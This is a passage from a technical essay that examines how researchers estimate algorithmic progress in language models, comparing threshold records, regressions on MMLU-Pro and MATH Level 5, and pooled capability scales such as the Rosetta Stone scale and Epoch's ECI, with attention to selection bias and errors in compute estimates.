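Removing models one at a time can't correct for a level whose data span only seven months. If we drop the level at 45 and keep Scher's other weights, the average is about 25×. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, but it is 13× when the analysis includes only "confident" compute estimates and 70× when it includes every model with an estimate.

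The commenter also saw the huge spread between levels as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that the method can't support any particular number, but replied that most of the rates were still well above the 3× a year he had previously believed. That reply is persuasive for catch-up progress on this index, since even the steadiest levels give about 10× a year. However, the 3× figure covered only pre-training.

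The index may also make progress look faster. Scher acknowledges that it gives a lot of weight to tool use and multi-step tasks, which developers hardly trained for two years earlier. An early model with low scores on these tasks may have lacked suitable training rather than compute. Averaging ten benchmarks hides this, and a separate threshold for each benchmark could show very fast progress on tool use and much slower progress on general knowledge.

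### Direct observations on a combined capability scale

Ho and colleagues had already made a similar check in Appendix C.2 of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used their own capability scale, which combines 38 benchmarks and puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and, within each band, looked for successive models that got there with less compute. They fitted a line to each band that had at least three such models.

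A band has an upper limit, so a much better model doesn't count as having matched an older one. This reduces the error from models that score far above a threshold but doesn't eliminate it, since 0.3 units is more than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The ten bands gave annual rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The two highest rates, 400× and 300×, come from bands that largely overlap (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6), so they provide less evidence than results from two separate bands would. Moving the band up by another 0.1 units reduced the rate to 10×, a drop that is hard to explain by any real difference in the speed of progress.

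Ho and colleagues also fixed the amount of compute and measured how quickly capability rose, finding a median of about 0.4 units a year. They estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, so this rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 11 each year. It is encouraging that the two methods agree, but both use the same models, and the conversion depends on the 0.39 figure, which is uncertain.

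They considered the direct method unreliable and used it only to check their main estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Treating this as a monthly rate of improvement would imply a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold.

### Why records overstate typical progress

As more models reach a given score, the smallest training compute among them can fall but never rise. Suppose training recipes never improve, and the compute of models that reach the score varies randomly, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. After 80 models, the smallest would on average have used about one-sixteenth the compute of a typical one. If the first model was typical and the other 79 came out over the next 29 months, this would look like progress of about 3× a year.

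Some of that variation reflects real differences between developers, and some comes from errors in the compute estimates. An estimate that is too low can create a false record, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model on a list. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200× a year because the database listed the wrong compute for a few models, including Aya Expanse 8B. He corrected the obvious mistakes, but smaller errors remain and favour models whose compute is listed too low.

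Training aimed at a benchmark has a similar effect. A small model can set a record because its developers prepared it for that kind of question, or because the questions had leaked into its training data, and one such model is enough to set the record. Both preparation and leakage become more likely as a benchmark gets older.

The typical model improves more slowly than the record for lowest training compute. Using the data that gave the 50-fold fall on MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues estimate by regression that the improvement shared by all developers was 7.5-fold. The record is still more useful for regulation, provided the compute figure is right.

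Missing compute figures for closed models can bias the rate in either direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 on the index before GPT-4 existed, but it had no compute estimate, so GPT-4 is the first model on the list at a score of 5. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, which would have made the line at 45 less steep. An efficient closed model released later could instead have set a new record and made a line steeper. The 50-fold result is less vulnerable to this bias because Mertens and colleagues found the same first and last models when they left out the closed models with the most speculative compute figures.

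### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In the same post, Scher predicted that within a year someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. In the comments, the critic of the analysis predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

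The date has passed, but the published index scores can't show whether either forecast was right because the index has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that produces it, reported that Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 in June with a score of 60, so no model had reached 65 on that version, although the best models were far ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. On September 4, Artificial Analysis added two harder tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy. By November it had moved to version 5.0, and Raschka's model gallery lists scores from different versions separately.

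Small models have improved. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model came within a point of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model in August. But a small model can use a lot of training compute. Assuming Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, it would fit Scher's central forecast only if its developers trained it on about 1.2 trillion tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on that many would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside both intervals. An even smaller model might still have met the forecast.

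Someone could settle the question by running the original ten benchmarks on recent small models. A rougher alternative is to use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model's score as 144 and its rank as 100th of 242, so about a hundred models have matched or beaten it. The one with the least training compute would give an approximate answer. This test would differ from the one Scher proposed, because a model can match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on one set of benchmarks and fall short on another.

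## Gains from regressions over many models on one benchmark

The threshold method relies on the few models that set records. Researchers can instead fit a regression to every model with a benchmark score and a compute figure. They use it to estimate how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in compute, and how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same compute. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the compute-equivalent gain in orders of magnitude.

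### An early regression on text prediction

*Algorithmic progress in language models* is the best-known estimate of this kind, though its data end in 2023. The researchers collected perplexity scores from about 200 papers and had enough information to use 231 models, of which they kept at most three per paper. The benchmarks were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. They fitted the equation

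$$L = \frac{A_j}{N^{a}}\,e^{-gt} + \frac{B_j}{D^{b}}\,e^{-ht}$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the size of the training dataset in tokens and t the time in years. The constants A and B differ by benchmark j. The exponents a and b, and the rates of progress g and h, are the same for all three.

In this equation, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(g/a) and D by e^(h/b). Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g/a + h/b) years. With the estimates in the original preprint (g = 0.004, a = 0.068, h = 0.036, b = 0.040), the halving time is about 8.7 months, close to the reported median of 8.4 months.

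The preprint gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months (5.3× to 1.8× per year). The published version kept the headline estimate of eight months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months (64× to 1.5× per year), which reflects the spread between different forms of the equation. The researchers' preferred form now gave 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

The eight-month figure assumes that progress was equally fast on all three benchmarks. The researchers tested about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. A version with separate rates for each benchmark predicted slightly better, but they chose a shared rate because it needs fewer parameters and is easier to interpret, so their data can't show that the rates were equal. Even equal rates on these benchmarks might not extend to other kinds, because all three measure text prediction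 and the two WikiText benchmarks share a test set.

Training data can also improve results on one of these benchmarks more than on the others. The preprint cites an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a 1.3-billion-parameter model's training data cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. A year of average progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change was worth nearly four years of progress on WikiText. It would probably have helped much less on newspaper text.

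A more basic objection is that the equation attributes to time gains that may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that growth in compute may explain most of the measured progress, because transformers' advantage over LSTMs, an older type of network, increases with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, gives a simple example. Suppose switching to transformers gives ten times as large a gain at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets, and nobody improves the method in between. A regression on time would still show a tenfold improvement over those seven years.

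*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same criticism of any estimate that counts whatever compute doesn't explain as progress. The original researchers did try versions in which transformers had their own exponents, or in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted the left-out models about as well as the preferred version, so the data are not enough to choose between them. The researchers also point out that halving the compute requirement every eight months implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

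### From a release period to a gain

Mertens and colleagues apply the idea to 809 models with MMLU-Pro scores, leaving out reasoning models because their data don't include the compute used during reasoning. Their regression is

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_i) = \beta_0 + \beta x_i + \delta_t + \nu_d + \varepsilon_i$$

where p is a model's score after a correction for guessing and x is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. The period effect δ shows how much higher models from a later period score at equal compute. The developer effect ν does the same for each developer, and ε is whatever remains. The logit form follows work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on observational scaling laws.

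To convert a period effect into a gain, they look for the factor M by which a model's compute would have to grow to raise its score by the same amount:

$$\beta\log_{10}(Mc) = \beta\log_{10}(c) + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = 10^{\delta/\beta}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal shift between two parallel score curves, and δ is the vertical distance between them. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 logits. At the same compute, models from July 2024 to March 2025 score 0.692 logits higher than those from October 2022 to September 2023, so δ is 0.692. The shift is 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877 decades of compute, a factor of about 7.5 (10^0.877). Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, the gain is roughly 3.5× a year.

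### How much the answer depends on the sample

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on 122 models from major developers, and on the halves of that group with less and more training compute. They published the slopes and period effects for all four samples, with standard errors. The gains below are calculated from those figures, and the intervals assume that errors in the slope and the period effect are independent:

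| Sample | Slope β | Effect of last period δ | Gain by middle period | Gain by last period | Approximate 95% interval for last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 ± 0.128 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 2 to 25 |
| Major developers (122) | 0.885 | 0.307 ± 0.230 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7 |
| Their smaller models (61) | 1.096 | 0.257 ± 0.468 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.2 to 12 |
| Their larger models (61) | 0.467 | 0.799 ± 0.271 | 40 | 51 | 2 to 1,300 |

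For major developers as a whole, and for their smaller models, the effect of the last period is less than two standard errors from zero, so these samples are consistent with no shared progress. A gain of 5 lies within all four intervals, so the table doesn't prove that the true gains differ. The intervals may well be too narrow, since the standard errors for major developers are based on at most ten companies.

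Much of the 51-fold gain comes from the flat slope. If larger models had the same slope as major developers' models in general, the same period effect would give an 8-fold gain.

The timing is also odd. In the full sample the gain is 7.8 by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) and 7.5 by the last, so all of the shared progress happens between the first two periods. If these estimates are taken literally, recipes improved at about 10× a year and then stopped improving for nine months. But the uncertainty is large enough that a further two- or threefold gain could have gone undetected.

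How the models are dated may contribute to this. Most of the scores come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and many entries are fine-tuned versions of older models. Only 211 base models account for 770 of the entries. A version uploaded in late 2024 counts as a late model even if its base model dates from 2023, which would make recent progress look slower. Because so many entries share a base model, the sample also contains much less independent information than 809 unrelated models would.

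### Does the slope change?

M is a single number only if the score curves are parallel. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the curves are parallel by letting the slope differ by period. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the middle one and 0.160 higher in the last. Neither increase was statistically significant, and they concluded that there was no evidence that the slope had changed.

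This is a weak test. The standard error of the last increase is 0.193, so the slope could have risen by as much as 0.54. Even with the estimated increase, from 0.642 to 0.802, the gain would be 3.6 times as large at a score of 60% as at 20%.

The test also checks only for changes over time, rather than differences between smaller and larger models. For major developers, the slope is 1.096 for smaller models and 0.467 for larger ones, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. Either a straight line in logits doesn't fit the whole range of compute or, as there is reason to suspect, something is wrong with the compute figures for large models.

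### MMLU-Pro compared with MATH Level 5

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. The gain from shared progress was 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. After accounting for compute, period and developer, they found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficiently on MATH Level 5. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

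The difference between 7.5 and 11 is well within the uncertainty. It is 0.17 decades, while the standard error of the MMLU-Pro gain alone is about 0.27. Most of the models appear in both datasets, so a better test would be to resample the developers repeatedly, calculate both gains from each sample and count how often the MATH gain is larger.

The difference between 41 and 186 looks more substantial, but these ratios are also sensitive to the slope. Raising the MMLU-Pro slope by one standard error would change the 41 to about 20, and lowering it by the same amount would change the 41 to about 135. Logits also exaggerate differences between very low scores, and many small models solve almost none of the MATH problems. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 logits, as much as going from 50% to 67%. So targeted training is a plausible explanation for the wider spread, but not the only one.

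### A clearer difference between benchmarks

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a sharper contrast with a simpler regression. Among the 56 base models they tested, those trained after November 2023 scored an estimated 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models at equal pretraining compute. There was no significant difference on HellaSwag or on ARC, a set of school science questions.

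The gain is 1 when the difference in score is zero, whatever the slope. The same set of newer models therefore had a gain above 1 on two benchmarks and close to 1 on two others.

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from practice with its type of question. MMLU gives the model four lettered options to choose from. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those two benchmarks in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When they scored MMLU by likelihood instead, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore depend on how the questions are asked as well as their subject.

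They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. Developers could therefore have achieved most of the apparent gain through fine-tuning, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because stronger models had written much of the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the older models some mathematics as well as familiarity with the task.

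Further tests in the paper show the same problem on both MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. This could explain the odd timing of the shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found, which appears between the period ending in September 2023 and the next one. Developers began to describe this kind of training in their technical reports at about that time. Such a gain is real under the definition of a recipe used here, which includes the training data, but we can infer little from it about other benchmarks.

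### When better recipes go with larger or smaller budgets

A regression assumes that, within a period, models with more compute don't have systematically better or worse recipes. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes the bias that results if they do.

If developers with better recipes also train larger models, scores rise with compute partly because the recipes improve too. The regression attributes the whole rise to compute, so it overestimates the slope and underestimates the gain. If developers with better recipes use less compute, it underestimates the slope and overestimates the gain.

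Both are plausible. A company with a large budget can also hire the best engineers. But a company with better methods can produce a leading model with a modest training run, while a rival has to make up the difference with scale, as many people suspect happened with Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

The size of the error follows from Whitfill's algebra. Let κ be the improvement in recipe, in decades, that goes with each extra decade of compute within a period, and let Δ be the growth in average compute between periods, also in decades. A regression with period effects then gives

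$$\log_{10} M_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\log_{10} M - \kappa\Delta}{1 + \kappa}$$

If the true gain is 5 and average compute grows tenfold, the estimated gain is 2.6 when κ is 0.2 and 13 when κ is −0.2. A fairly weak relation between recipes and budgets can therefore produce a fivefold range of estimates.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. He set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between recipe quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The estimates depend on how much he assumed recipes vary between developers, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

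He roughly estimates the bias in the eight-month figure. The exponent on training data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the regression. Since the rate of progress is divided by this exponent, the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months.

That correction is probably much too large. The experiments subtract a minimum loss that no amount of data can remove, while the regression leaves it out. This omission makes the exponent smaller, but it also shrinks the estimated effect of time by about the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. The original researchers tried adding a minimum loss and got similar exponents, but their fit put the minimum at about zero, so this check isn't very informative. Whitfill himself says the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection.

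He recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute themselves, or data in which something changes developers' compute budgets without affecting their recipes. An unexpected chip shortage might do this. In their work on a combined capability scale, Ho and colleagues address part of the problem by estimating the slope only from models that share a recipe.

### Errors in the compute figures

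Random errors in compute have the same effect as a negative κ. If a model's compute figure is too high, the model appears to have used more compute and a worse recipe than it did. If such errors make up a fifth of the variation in log compute that remains within periods and developers, κ is −0.2, and a true gain of 5 in the example above would again appear to be 13.

Some of the compute figures are guesses. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models, mostly closed ones, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. The counts for GPT-4.5 imply 10^27.6 FLOP of training compute. At that level, the published coefficients predict a score about 0.5 logits higher than GPT-4.5 achieved. The gap could mean that its training recipe was inefficient for an OpenAI model, but a compute estimate about four times too high would produce the same gap.

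These guesses matter more for the claim that scale explains most progress among the best models than for the 7.5-fold gain. The score rose by 2.5 logits from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The regression attributes 2.9 logits to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer. These add up to more than the actual rise because GPT-4.5 scored below its prediction and Llama 2 70B scored above its own, which together subtract 1.3 logits.

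To check this, they removed the 16 models and repeated the analysis with the remaining 793. DeepSeek-V3 became the best model, with 10^25.8 FLOP, and compute still contributed 1.5 logits. However, that FLOP figure also appears to be wrong. It matches the usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, if we count all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 10^24.5 FLOP, or 18 times less.

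With the lower figure and the same slope, compute contributes only 0.5 logits. The scores of 30.2% and 73.2% differ by 1.8 logits (the paper's table gives 2.5, apparently by mistake), so most of the improvement would come from the recipe. The check therefore doesn't support the conclusion that scale dominates.

If other mixture-of-experts models have the same error, it will have affected the main regression too. Such models became more common over the period, so the error would make recent models look less efficient and the shared gain too small. Overstated compute for the largest models would also flatten the slope among them, and might explain part of the 0.467 in the table. A flatter slope makes gains look larger, so we can't tell from the published results whether correcting the error would raise or lower the 7.5. Correcting the parameter counts and rerunning the regression would be an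 easy improvement, as the data and code are public.

Compute figures can also be too low. For a fine-tuned model, Mertens and colleagues generally count only the tokens used to train its base model. Leaving out the fine-tuning tokens makes little difference, but the omission is larger for a distilled model like Minitron 4B, whose figure leaves out the training of its teacher. This makes the recipes of small distilled models look excellent at low compute, which is another source of negative κ.

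### What developer effects correct for

Developer effects remove constant differences between companies. Without them, the period effect would rise whenever efficient developers released a larger share of the models, even if nobody's recipe had improved.

In the full sample, DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure probably reflects its small Phi models, which it trained partly on textbook-style material written by larger models. Other estimates are very uncertain. OpenAI's effect of 0.805 logits converts to a factor of about 10, but its standard error is 0.692, so the true factor could be below 1 or in the hundreds.

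The 7.5-fold gain excludes these advantages, so it isn't the total improvement in recipes. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half (measured in logits) of the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro to the difference between Google and Nvidia.

The correction is incomplete. Each company gets one effect for the whole period, because there are too few models to estimate how it changed. If a company improves faster than the others, its extra progress ends up partly in the period effect and partly in the remainder. Developer effects also don't account for differences between one company's own models, which can be large, as the 41-fold spread on MMLU-Pro shows. The bias that Whitfill describes therefore remains if a company uses its best recipe for its largest model, or distils its best small models from larger ones.

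Developer effects also determine which models inform the estimate of shared progress. A company whose models all come from one period contributes almost nothing to the period effect, because the company's own effect absorbs any advantage its models have. Most of the evidence comes from the 687 models outside the major developers. Mertens and colleagues sort their developers into three groups by average training compute and give each group a single effect. If better developers joined a group over time, the regression would count the resulting improvement as shared progress. This could partly explain why the gain is 7.5 in the full sample but only 2.2 among the major developers.

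## Scaling laws fitted across model families and benchmarks

A regression on one benchmark can use only the models tested on it. Some researchers therefore pool scores from many benchmarks and model families and fit an observational scaling law, which relates compute to performance in already released models. Pooling gives each estimate much more data, but it can also limit how much the gain may differ between benchmarks. The simplest version assumes the gain is the same on every benchmark.

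### From scores to capabilities to compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Their scaling law has three parts:

$$B_i \approx \gamma_i \cdot S, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log F + \nu_f, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) \approx \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

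The first part reduces a model's scores B on the standard benchmarks to a few capabilities S, using weights γ from principal component analysis. Three capabilities account for about 97% of the variance in scores, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of the scores on all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

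In the second part, each family f turns training compute F into capabilities at its own efficiency, with its own starting level ν and rate θ. Within most families, the first capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The third part is a logistic curve that links the capabilities to the score p on another benchmark. Its weights β are specific to that benchmark but the same for every family.

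For models within one family, the second and third parts combine into an ordinary score curve, logit(p) = w log F + b. Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as a reference family and ask how much compute it would need to match any other model m:

$$\log \bar F_m = \frac{\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha - b}{w}$$

They call the result the model's Llama-2-equivalent FLOP and plot it on the horizontal axis of their graphs. Dividing this number by the model's actual training compute gives a compute-equivalent gain over Llama 2.

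This gain can differ between benchmarks. If the second part holds exactly for Llama 2, the formula becomes

$$\log \bar F_m = \frac{\beta \cdot (S_m - \nu)}{\beta \cdot \theta}$$

where ν and θ are Llama 2's. With only one capability, β would cancel and every benchmark would give the same answer. With three, a benchmark that puts more weight on programming gives a larger gain to a family that is good at programming.

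The published scores suggest that these differences are large. Llama 2 70B used exactly ten times as much compute as Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), so a line through their logits gives the slope per decade directly. The gains below come from such a line for each benchmark, after a correction for guessing, with no pooling:

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Qwen1.5-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen's gain | Phi-2's gain |
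|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 49.4 | 8 | 220 |
| MMLU | 43.8 | 69.8 | 62.0 | 57.9 | 2.6 | 14 |
| ARC, harder part | 53.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 14 |
| HellaSwag | 77.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 0.6 | 2 |
| WinoGrande | 74.0 | 83.7 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

Qwen1.5-7B is about eight times as efficient as Llama 2 on programming and considerably less efficient on common sense. Each of these numbers is weakly supported because it relies on a line through only two models, and the gain of 220 also depends on extending that line well past Llama 2 70B. But Qwen's gains on MMLU and HellaSwag need no extrapolation, and one is above 1 while the other is below it.

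Phi-2's compute figures exclude the compute that other models used to write part of its training text. Even so, its training recipe worked poorly for some tasks. On XWinograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to in several languages, Phi-2 scored 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. BLOOM-3B, from a family trained on many languages, scored 66% with about a quarter of the compute.

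### What the held-out tests cover

Ruan and colleagues fitted their law to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted how the other 30 would score on new tasks. They chose tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from the capabilities were much more accurate than those from training compute. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of the usual compute because too many smaller models already had nearly perfect scores.

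They also predicted GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, using only weaker models. In May 2024 they published their fitted curves, before future models were released. By September they had checked the curves against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves extrapolated well to these too.

These are good results, but they test only the third part of the law. In each case the researchers used the larger model's known scores on the standard benchmarks to predict another score, so they didn't have to predict its capabilities from its compute. A compute-equivalent gain depends on that prediction, which for Llama 2 is based on three models. The method can place GPT-4 on the Llama 2 scale without a figure for how much compute OpenAI used, but nobody can calculate GPT-4's gain without one.

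Researchers can also use the law to measure how much a technique adds on one benchmark. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts, both against Llama-2-equivalent compute. The horizontal distance between the curves is the technique's gain, measured in Llama-2-equivalent compute, though they did not calculate it. The Phi models began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at much lower compute than other families did, but their scores then rose more slowly, so a single figure for the technique's gain would be misleading even on GSM8K.

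Repeating this on a new benchmark takes fairly few models. A well-chosen set of 12 reproduced the main trends that Ruan and colleagues had found with 47.

### Separate skills with shared slopes

Fitting a separate slope for each family requires several models per family, and many families have only two or three. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo and colleagues instead let families differ only in their starting level on each skill, so one small model is enough to estimate a new family's starting levels. The method therefore can't capture an advantage that comes from a training recipe improving faster with scale.

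*Sloth* uses a few shared skills to model scores on 12 benchmarks across 30 model families. To test the fit, it leaves out all but the smallest model of a family and predicts the scores of the larger ones. The errors are similar to or smaller than those of a version that fits each benchmark without shared skills. Reducing 12 benchmarks to a few skills therefore seems to lose little that matters for prediction.

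The version with three skills predicted best on the families that had scores for all 12 benchmarks:

- Reasoning has high loadings on GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, among others. It depends mainly on the number of parameters.
- Knowledge has high loadings on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It responds strongly to both parameters and training tokens.
- Instruction following has a high loading on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as using a keyword a set number of times.

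Instruction tuning (further training on examples of following instructions) raised the third skill in every family shown. The increase was much larger than the one from raising compute from the smallest to the largest amount in the data. The compute-equivalent gain on IFEval would therefore be very large, but impossible to estimate precisely, because no model in the data had enough compute to match the effect without tuning. The effects on reasoning and knowledge were mixed, so the gain on GSM8K or HellaSwag could be below 1.

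The names of the skills shouldn't be taken too seriously, because researchers can rotate the axes of a fit like this, exchanging one set of skills for another, without changing any predicted score. Maia Polo and colleagues chose the rotation that was easiest to interpret, but the instruction-following axis lost its clear meaning when they used four skills instead of three. A gain in "reasoning" therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, while a gain on GSM8K depends only on the predicted scores.

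### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* pools the most data of the studies in this section. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through a third model tested on both. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

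They used no information about compute or release dates to build the scale. Those come in afterwards, through the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and b is the quality of the recipe. First they estimated k from families whose members share a recipe. The original Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave an average of 0.168. Then they calculated b for the models that were the most capable at release, excluding distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The annual rate is

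$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 5.9$$

or about 6× a year. When they instead followed the models with the best recipes for their compute, whether or not these were the most capable, the rate was about 9×.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Source of k | k | Rise in b per year | Annual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
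| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |

A lower k raises the rate twice over. It reduces the share of progress that the calculation credits to compute, which makes b rise faster, and it also makes each unit of b worth more compute. Substituting b = C − k ln F shows both effects in one formula:

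$$\ln(\text{annual rate}) = \frac{\Delta C}{k} - \Delta \ln F$$

All four rows fit roughly the same history, in which each year capability rose by about 0.6 units and training compute grew about 5.5-fold. Putting these two numbers into the formula gives 5×, 4×, 27× and 3×. The 27× would be 22× if k were 0.125 instead of 0.12, so rounding k can noticeably change the result.

The intervals are also too narrow because they reflect only the scatter in b over time. They don't include the error in k, even though each family's k comes from a line fitted to just four models.

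Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k. Distilling the smaller models from the largest would lower it, but to their knowledge Meta didn't do this. They kept the family in the average, though they called its estimates more suspicious. In the last row, by contrast, fitting a line through models with different training recipes makes k too high and the rate too low. When Ho and colleagues stopped excluding distilled models, they could add a fourth family, Qwen2.5, whose k of 0.15 gave a rate of 8× a year.

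The difference between the families may also be real. If Llama 3.1's capability rises more slowly with compute than Llama 2's, then 4× and 20× can both be correct, the first measured in Llama 2's compute and the second in Llama 3.1's. An annual rate would then need to be stated relative to a named reference family.

### What a single scale can say about one benchmark

A single scale gives each recipe only one gain, so the same 6× a year applies to a trivia test and a programming test, regardless of how scores on each changed.

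Pooling helps where data are missing or noisy. If nobody has tested a model on a benchmark, the fit can predict its score from its results on other benchmarks. The fit can also smooth out scores that were high or low by chance. But a predicted score contains no new information about the benchmark, so a gain calculated from it would just be the average gain across benchmarks.

The differences between actual and predicted scores show where the assumption of equal gains fails. The fit is good for most benchmarks with plenty of data, and explains 81% of the variance on average for those with more than 40 scores. It is worse for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GeoBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash lower. On GeoBench, Gemini models scored higher than predicted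 and several Claude models lower.

Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. It is stronger evidence against a single compute-equivalent gain for all benchmarks, because the two developers swap places between the two tests. If the fit had only underestimated Claude's capability, Claude would have beaten the fit's predictions on both. An older training recipe would need a different amount of extra compute to match Claude on each benchmark.

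In a second check, Ho and colleagues fitted the scale separately to nine recent benchmarks on which large developers had reported results and to ten on which they hadn't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about twice as much compute when k is 0.168. Random splits often produced differences nearly as large, so this one could be due to chance. Averaging over nine or ten benchmarks would also hide any specialisation within each group.

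### Epoch's indices for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI refits the whole index with every new result, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Each index keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

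In September 2026, Epoch AI gave these values:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
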